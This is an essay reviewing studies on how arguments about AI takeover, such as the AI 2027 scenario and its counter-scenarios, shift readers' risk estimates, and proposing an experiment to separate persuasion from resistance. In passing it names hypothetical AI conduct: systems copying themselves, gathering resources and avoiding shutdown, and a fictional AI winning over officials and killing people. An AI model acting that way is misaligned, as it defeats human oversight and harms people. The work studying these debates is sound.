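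Who delivers a message may matter more to polarization than whether it comes early. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on political conversations with 1,983 people in the United States. Polarization fell when people talked with an ally who disagreed with them or an opponent who agreed. A counter-scenario from a worried safety researcher might therefore reduce polarization among readers more than the same text from a known sceptic. Corrections can also widen disagreement, and they are most likely to work when the source has a reputation for being unbiased, according to a related study summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *How rational inference about authority debunking*.

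There is little sign that inoculation drives groups apart, but everyone in these studies got the same inoculation, usually against claims the researchers knew to be misleading. With AI futures, each camp could inoculate its own readers against the other's account. Suppose believers are at 40% and sceptics at 10%, and reading the other side's account would lower the believers by ten points and raise the sceptics by six. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 14. If each camp's inoculation reduced the effect of the other's account by a third, the gap would shrink only to about 19. Inoculation would then preserve some of the disagreement without driving the groups apart.

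### Eight weeks with the other side's case

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tested whether studying full-strength arguments at length could close such a gap over AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

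The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Many possible AI takeovers would not count, since people could lose control of the world and still survive in large numbers.

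| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Percentage points understate how much the sceptics moved, since their median odds rose by a fifth while the concerned group's fell by a quarter. But the sceptics' mean fell, and about as many of them lowered their forecasts as raised them.

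Even the concerned group's shift may have had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group that had only followed the news, so it is impossible to tell how much the eight weeks of argument contributed.

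Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. One concerned participant summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

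Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views, though theory had not, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without any. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical pair only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

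Arithmetic partly explains why sceptics expect their views to change little. A sceptic who gives an outcome a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. We should therefore see small expected changes from responsive sceptics as well as stubborn ones.

Similar stalemates have occurred elsewhere. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the institute's earlier tournament did not materially move either side, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Scholars who do joint research with their opponents also seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had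 not, while 41% said it was complicated.

### What has happened to the questions since

Most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve in 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores 38 questions from the earlier tournament that already have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts 8.6%.

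This falls short of vindicating concerned readers. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. More importantly, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk.

Participants in the 2023 project also said that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for them. So a sceptic who was astonished by the Olympiad result but kept a low forecast for 2100 may have been consistent, because that forecast rested on doubts about what capable AI would do. The surprise is still a good reason to hold the forecast less confidently, since the sceptic had been wrong about something important about AI.

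### When a firm view is justified

Good judgement sometimes requires firmness. The people in Cook and colleagues' experiment who still accepted human-caused warming after reading the petition were right to, because a long list of signatures from people without expertise is poor evidence against a large body of research. People also don't have to change their minds when they hear an argument they have already taken into account.

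Certainty is justified when it reflects how much evidence a view rests on. Suppose Nora's 10% is the average of four forecasts she trusts equally. If a fifth forecaster she trusts just as much says 60%, she should move to 20%. If her 10% is instead the average of 49 forecasts, a fiftieth forecast of 60% should move her only to 11%, because she already has more evidence. Resisting one persuasive story doesn't give a reader as much evidence as 45 more forecasts would, so a reader who becomes that much more certain after resisting one is overconfident.

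It is hard to say whose firmness about AI futures is justified. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on forecasters' accuracy covers questions no more than two years ahead. The institute's own scores give little reason to trust either group more about 2100. This doesn't settle where an ignorant person should start, because the camps disagree about whether the good outcome or the bad one needs the longer chain of events, but it does count against treating either 0.1% or 25% as knowledge. Several sceptics accepted this in practice. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so people can differ widely in their estimates but much less on how seriously to take the problem.

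Waiting for agreement may not help either. For both groups, one of the most informative signs was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on this sign is sensible if peers change their minds because they have learned something. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can keep its view even though each member is willing to change.

Later evidence may also fail to settle the disagreement, because people interpret it through their existing expectations. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who fears AI may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a trivial incident that only technically counts, so they would respond differently to the same "yes".

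A reader can guard against entrenchment by writing down in advance precisely which result would change her estimate, and by how much. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a concerned participant who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain finding is 20% likely and would drop to 6.2% if it came. If it doesn't come, she has to rise to 29.7%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, must average 25%. If the finding comes and she stays near 25%, she has responded less than she said it deserved. She might have a good reason, such as having since learned that the test is easy to cheat. If she doesn't, an observer could call her entrenched without knowing whether a catastrophe is coming.

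## Experiments on AI-risk arguments and the trial still missing

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on other subjects, such as vaccines, elections and climate change. A few researchers have tested arguments about AI itself, though none seems to have given readers two rival accounts of the AI future and varied the order. Their results show roughly how much such arguments change people's views, and how easy it is to misinterpret those changes.

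### Risk arguments with the objections attached

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from September 2024, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI is to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

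In some rounds, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument for risk. Of the people who saw these lists, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. People often lowered it while calling the argument fairly compelling.

A sign test shows how surprising this split is. It ignores the 12 who didn't move and asks how often 28 coin tosses would divide at least as unevenly as 21 to 7:

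2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.013

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 80 tries.

The main round had about 500 people and no counterarguments. In it, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. If roughly 100 people raised it and 75 lowered it, the same test gives p ≈ 0.07, so even the small rise could be due to chance.

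AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments probably turned a slight rise into a fall, but the two results come from separate rounds that may have differed in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned people to see the counterarguments. With counterarguments, 70% of people changed their estimate, twice the share in the main round. AI Impacts found that people who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. A slider could explain the extra changes, but not why most of them were downwards.

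The results for the control argument are a bigger concern. This argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but it appeared under the same heading about threats to humanity as the rest. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It ranked third from the bottom at raising risk estimates, but overall its results were similar to the others'. Some people may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Other responses are harder to explain. For example, one participant rated an argument for risk 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

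The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader's comment on the page suggests this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates. Participants' own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so a figure meant to alarm people would have given most of those who trust experts a reason to lower their estimates.

Even if the counterarguments caused the fall, it wouldn't be an inoculation effect, because people read the argument and the objections together, no attack came later, and nobody answered the objections. Butzer's account of preemption would predict a fall here, because readers can infer from a list of objections that informed people disagree. A simple tendency to side with whatever they read last could also produce one.

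Another comment on the page suggests following each counterargument with a response, which would make the text similar to McGuire's refutational defence. The commenter hopes this would cancel the effect of merely seeing that a counterargument exists, but admits it might "just" reverse the direction again. A future poll could randomly give people the argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies. If estimates rose, fell and rose again across the three groups, the readers would resemble Alexander, who was convinced by each rebuttal in turn when he read books on Velikovsky.

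### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's case to an audience at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Soares then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. One counterargument was that language models learn from human data and so may be better placed to interpret human goals. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

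*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their average confidence in that estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with those in the AI Impacts polls.

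Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so being near the top of the scale doesn't explain why the well-informed people's estimates held steady. They may have become entrenched, or they may have already taken Soares's arguments into account. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people.

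The newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.80 points. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. That may be right, but an hour with one able advocate could also leave a newcomer more confident than the evidence justifies. A second evening with Narayanan as the speaker would have helped distinguish between these explanations. If the newcomers had readily moved back toward their original estimates, that would have shown that their new confidence had not made them hard to persuade.

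The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with that title, and their answers averaged 50.5% before it began. AI researchers answering a similar question in a 2023 survey averaged 16.2%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. The speaker, Soares, also co-wrote the paper, so he has a stake in how people read the results.

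### Experiments with one account per reader

Larger experiments with random assignment avoid several of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

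The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that their capability question might be mixing up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. These figures therefore don't show how much people changed their estimates of the chance of takeover.

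The experiments mainly tested a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, catastrophic headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. In the next, perceived impact was 0.11 points higher with those headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophic ones.

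This suggests that a takeover narrative needn't make readers dismiss every other concern about AI. But present harms and a later takeover can both be real, whereas a counter-scenario contradicts the takeover narrative. None of the participants went on to read an opposing account.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the predicted date of job losses from AI. According to their paper's abstract, as given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to receive either no forecast or one saying that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Nearer dates generally did not raise concern more than later ones.

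The study took place in March 2024, when the nearest forecast date was less than three years away. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible. But a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differed, so this result doesn't establish that distant dates frighten people more. If dates matter as little for worry about takeover as they did for worry about job loss, a counter-scenario that only postpones the takeover may leave its readers about as worried as *AI 2027* does.

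Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation stubborn, but participants may just have doubted a forecast of human-level AI within two years, and doubting a claim for good reason isn't stubborn.

Two smaller studies used longer texts about catastrophe. One of them, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), analysed responses from 97 Americans who had read excerpts from three articles on severe risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for the belief closest to takeover, that humans might lose control of AI. The study used different statements about control before and after the reading, which would have made a small change harder to detect.

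Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The readings did not differ significantly in how they changed the experts' views. Field suggests that the experts had firm worldviews and may have been defensive. But only 87 of the 111 participants reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.85 or more, twice the average effect of inoculation, so it could have missed a sizable effect of the vivid scenario.

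### The nearest designs

*AI 2027* is a story, and the best recent evidence of how stories about hypothetical futures affect people comes from other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives in a hypothetical future, with an AI system suggesting the next few words. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the scenario was that cuts to science funding had delayed a medical appointment by 14 months. In the other, with 894 people, it was that a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

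Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same topic, the writers felt closer to the danger by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Their support for policies against it rose by 0.16 and 0.54. Stories that make two dangers feel closer by similar amounts can therefore have quite different effects on policy support. On science funding, the effect on policy views came from people who knew little about the subject, much as newcomers' views changed most at Harvard.

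Other researchers have used the two-stage sequence that inoculation requires. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning and others did not. Everyone then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to change their beliefs. In one of the studies, a third group also learned the model's specific motives. The researchers measured beliefs before the warning and after the conversation.

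That works for a general warning, which doesn't argue a position on the topic. Because a counter-scenario also tries to persuade people directly, the same two measurements would combine the effects of persuasion and resistance.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial that does include opposed accounts. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated theorem in economics. Because each person sees only one video, the trial can compare the two accounts but can't show whether seeing one first changes how people respond to the other.

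### A proposal for the missing trial

Nobody has run the trial proposed here. Each participant would read two texts a week apart. In one half of the trial, participants would first read either a counter-scenario or a neutral text. A week later, half of each group would read a takeover narrative and the other half a second neutral text. The other half of the trial would swap the counter-scenario and the takeover narrative. All participants would estimate the chance of an AI takeover right after the second text and again a month later.

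The participants who never read an opposing account show what people estimate after reading the first text alone. Without this group, the researchers would have to ask everyone for an estimate before the second text. Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest that this could make people commit to an opinion and then defend it.

The counter-scenario should state the case for takeover and answer it, since inoculation theory predicts that this kind protects people. With more money, the researchers could add a version that never mentions takeover, to find out how much of the protection comes from the answers. The neutral texts should be stories of similar length about something else. Ashkinaze and colleagues handled their own neutral condition well by having people use the same writing system to describe meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

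*AI 2027* is too long for most paid participants, so the trial would need a shorter version. Kokotajlo's group could approve the shortened takeover narrative, and Narayanan and Kapoor could approve the counter-scenario, so that neither side could complain that its view had been misrepresented. Using two versions of each account, by different writers, would also reduce the risk that the result depended on one writer's talent.

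The other experiments show some practical problems to avoid. The answer format should stay the same each time, preferably a text box, because sliders introduce changes of their own and AI Impacts found that buttons produced substantially lower estimates. Researchers also need to check that people have read the texts without undoing the random assignment. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, which removed 3% of people who read about catastrophe but 19% of those who read one of the descriptions of language models, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Testing people's reading on an unrelated passage before assigning them to groups would avoid this.

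### Separating resistance from persuasion

Suppose the first half of the trial produced these average estimates of the chance of takeover. The numbers are invented.

| First text | Neutral text second | Takeover narrative second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Counter-scenario | 10% | 16% | 6 points |

The takeover narrative raises estimates by ten points among unprepared readers, from 15% to 25%, and by six points among those who read the counter-scenario first, from 10% to 16%. Resistance is therefore four points. The counter-scenario's direct persuasion is five points, because it lowers estimates from 15% to 10% among people who don't read the takeover narrative. A researcher who compared only the two groups that read the takeover narrative would find 25% and 16%, and might credit inoculation with all nine points.

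Part of the four-point difference comes from the groups' different starting points. The takeover narrative moved unprepared readers from 15% to 25%, multiplying their odds by 1.89. The same multiplier would have moved readers who saw the counter-scenario first from 10% to 17.3%, a rise of 7.3 points instead of 10. Their lower starting point therefore accounts for 2.7 of the four points. They actually reached 16%, and only the remaining 1.3 points suggest that the counter-scenario made the later argument less persuasive.

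The half of the participants who read the texts in reverse order provide a further check. By the same arithmetic, the counter-scenario multiplies an unprepared reader's odds by 0.63. A reader who gives each text the weight an unprepared reader would ends at 17.3% in either order. If readers who began with the takeover narrative end at 19% after reading the counter-scenario, each account has given some protection against the other, and the order of reading changes the final estimate by three points. If they end at 14% instead, the account read last has the advantage. The estimates a month later would show how much of either gap remains.

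This arithmetic treats each average as one person's estimate. In a real trial, the researchers would convert each answer to odds before averaging and state in advance which scale they would rely on. Otherwise, they could look at both results and then emphasize whichever seemed more impressive, four points or 1.3.

### How many readers it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. For a simple difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each is

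n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80%. With d = 0.2 this gives about 390. That would be enough to test direct persuasion, by comparing the counter-scenario with the neutral text among people who faced no attack.

Resistance is a difference between two differences, so estimating it takes four averages instead of two. This doubles the variance of the estimate, and so doubles the number of readers needed to about 780 per group. The two halves of the trial can share the group that reads only neutral texts, which leaves seven groups and about 5,500 readers.

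They would all have to finish the trial. In the Australian radio experiment, only 55% of people came back after about two weeks. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 10,000 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited slightly more than that across their three experiments, so the trial would be expensive but possible. Asking each person for an estimate before the first text could reduce the number needed. If these estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them would roughly halve the required sample.

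An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable guess, close to the 0.22 by which inoculation outperformed supportive messages in Banas and Rains's meta-analysis. If estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect equals the four points in the example. The 1.3 points that remained after allowing for different starting places would be much harder to detect and would require about 7,000 people per group.

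The trial also can't measure resistance unless the takeover narrative changes people's estimates in the first place. The short arguments in the main AI Impacts round raised estimates by an average of 1.3 points. If a shortened *AI 2027* raised them no further, even a counter-scenario that blocked its whole effect would produce only 1.3 points of resistance. The researchers should therefore first test the takeover narrative on a few hundred people, and rewrite it or give up if it barely changes their estimates.

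### Measuring judgement before the future arrives

To test whether Nora had become a better judge, the trial would also need questions whose answers don't depend on whether a takeover is coming.

One way is to plant errors in the second text. A sound step might be that if coding is half of AI research, making it thirty times faster roughly doubles the overall speed. In the flawed version, the premise would be the same, but the conclusion would be that research goes fifteen times as fast. Readers would mark the steps they thought didn't follow, and the researchers would count errors caught and sound steps wrongly marked, as in signal detection. Half of the readers would see the sound version of each step and half the flawed one, so a step that looks suspicious even when sound couldn't distort the result.

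The test should include errors that favour each side. The example above exaggerates the pace of progress. Another error might understate it by saying that a quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in two years, when it grows sixteenfold. Suppose that after reading the counter-scenario, Nora catches four out of five errors that speed the story up but only one out of five that slow it down, while an unprepared reader catches half of each kind. Both catch about five in ten overall, but Nora has learned to check one side's sums more closely than the other's. The accuracy text may have had the same effect on readers in the climate study.

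This test is limited because someone can be good at arithmetic but poor at deciding how far to trust a claim about deceptive AI. The planted errors also need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, or people will score well by noticing obvious mistakes. At the end, the researchers would have to tell everyone which steps they had altered, or some readers would keep believing the errors.

Another way is to ask for forecasts that resolve within months and grade them with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If Nora gives 30% to something that happens, she scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If she had said 60%, she would have scored 0.16.

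All 5,500 readers would be forecasting the same events, so even in a trial this large, an unusual few months could make one group seem better at forecasting by chance if there were only twenty questions. Adding questions on different subjects would help more than adding readers.

### When resisting costs accuracy

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

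Todd had expected faster AI progress than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received.

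Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though it was too cautious on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

A reader who read a sceptical account in early 2025 and then resisted every claim of fast progress would therefore have ended up with less accurate beliefs, but an inoculation experiment would have counted that resistance as a success.

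But Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Resisting predictions of rapid economic upheaval would have improved a reader's score. Suppose that in 2025 an unprepared reader of *AI 2027* gave a 60% chance to a FrontierMath score above 50% by the end of 2026, and a 40% chance to a large effect on employment by then. A reader who had begun with the counter-scenario said 30% and 10%. If employment holds steady to the end of the year, they score:

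| | FrontierMath above 50% | Large effect on employment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared reader | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Counter-scenario first | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The prepared reader was more sceptical by the same 30 points on both questions, which made her judgment worse on the first and better on the second. Whether she looks like a better or worse judge overall depends on the mix of questions, so the researchers would have to choose the questions before they knew the answers, ideally with both camps proposing some of them. A good reader would have been less sceptical about capabilities and more sceptical about their effects, which is close to the position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

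The evidence also covers only the last 18 months. Most of the misses on capabilities happened because a faster trend that began in 2024 continued when many forecasters expected it to slow down. Someone who answered "faster than you think" to everything would have done well on those questions without any insight, but would do badly if the trend slowed. A fair test would have to run long enough to include some periods when progress fell short of expectations.

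Fast progress also doesn't imply takeover. A system can score 94% on FrontierMath and still follow instructions, and none of the forecasts that Todd scored was about whether AI systems will escape human control. Questions closer to takeover would help, such as whether METR will report within a year that a model avoided shutdown in a test. Good forecasts on such questions would show that a reader understands an early step of *AI 2027*, but they would be much weaker evidence that the reader understands the later steps, in which Agent-5 wins over officials and generals and its successor kills nearly everyone.
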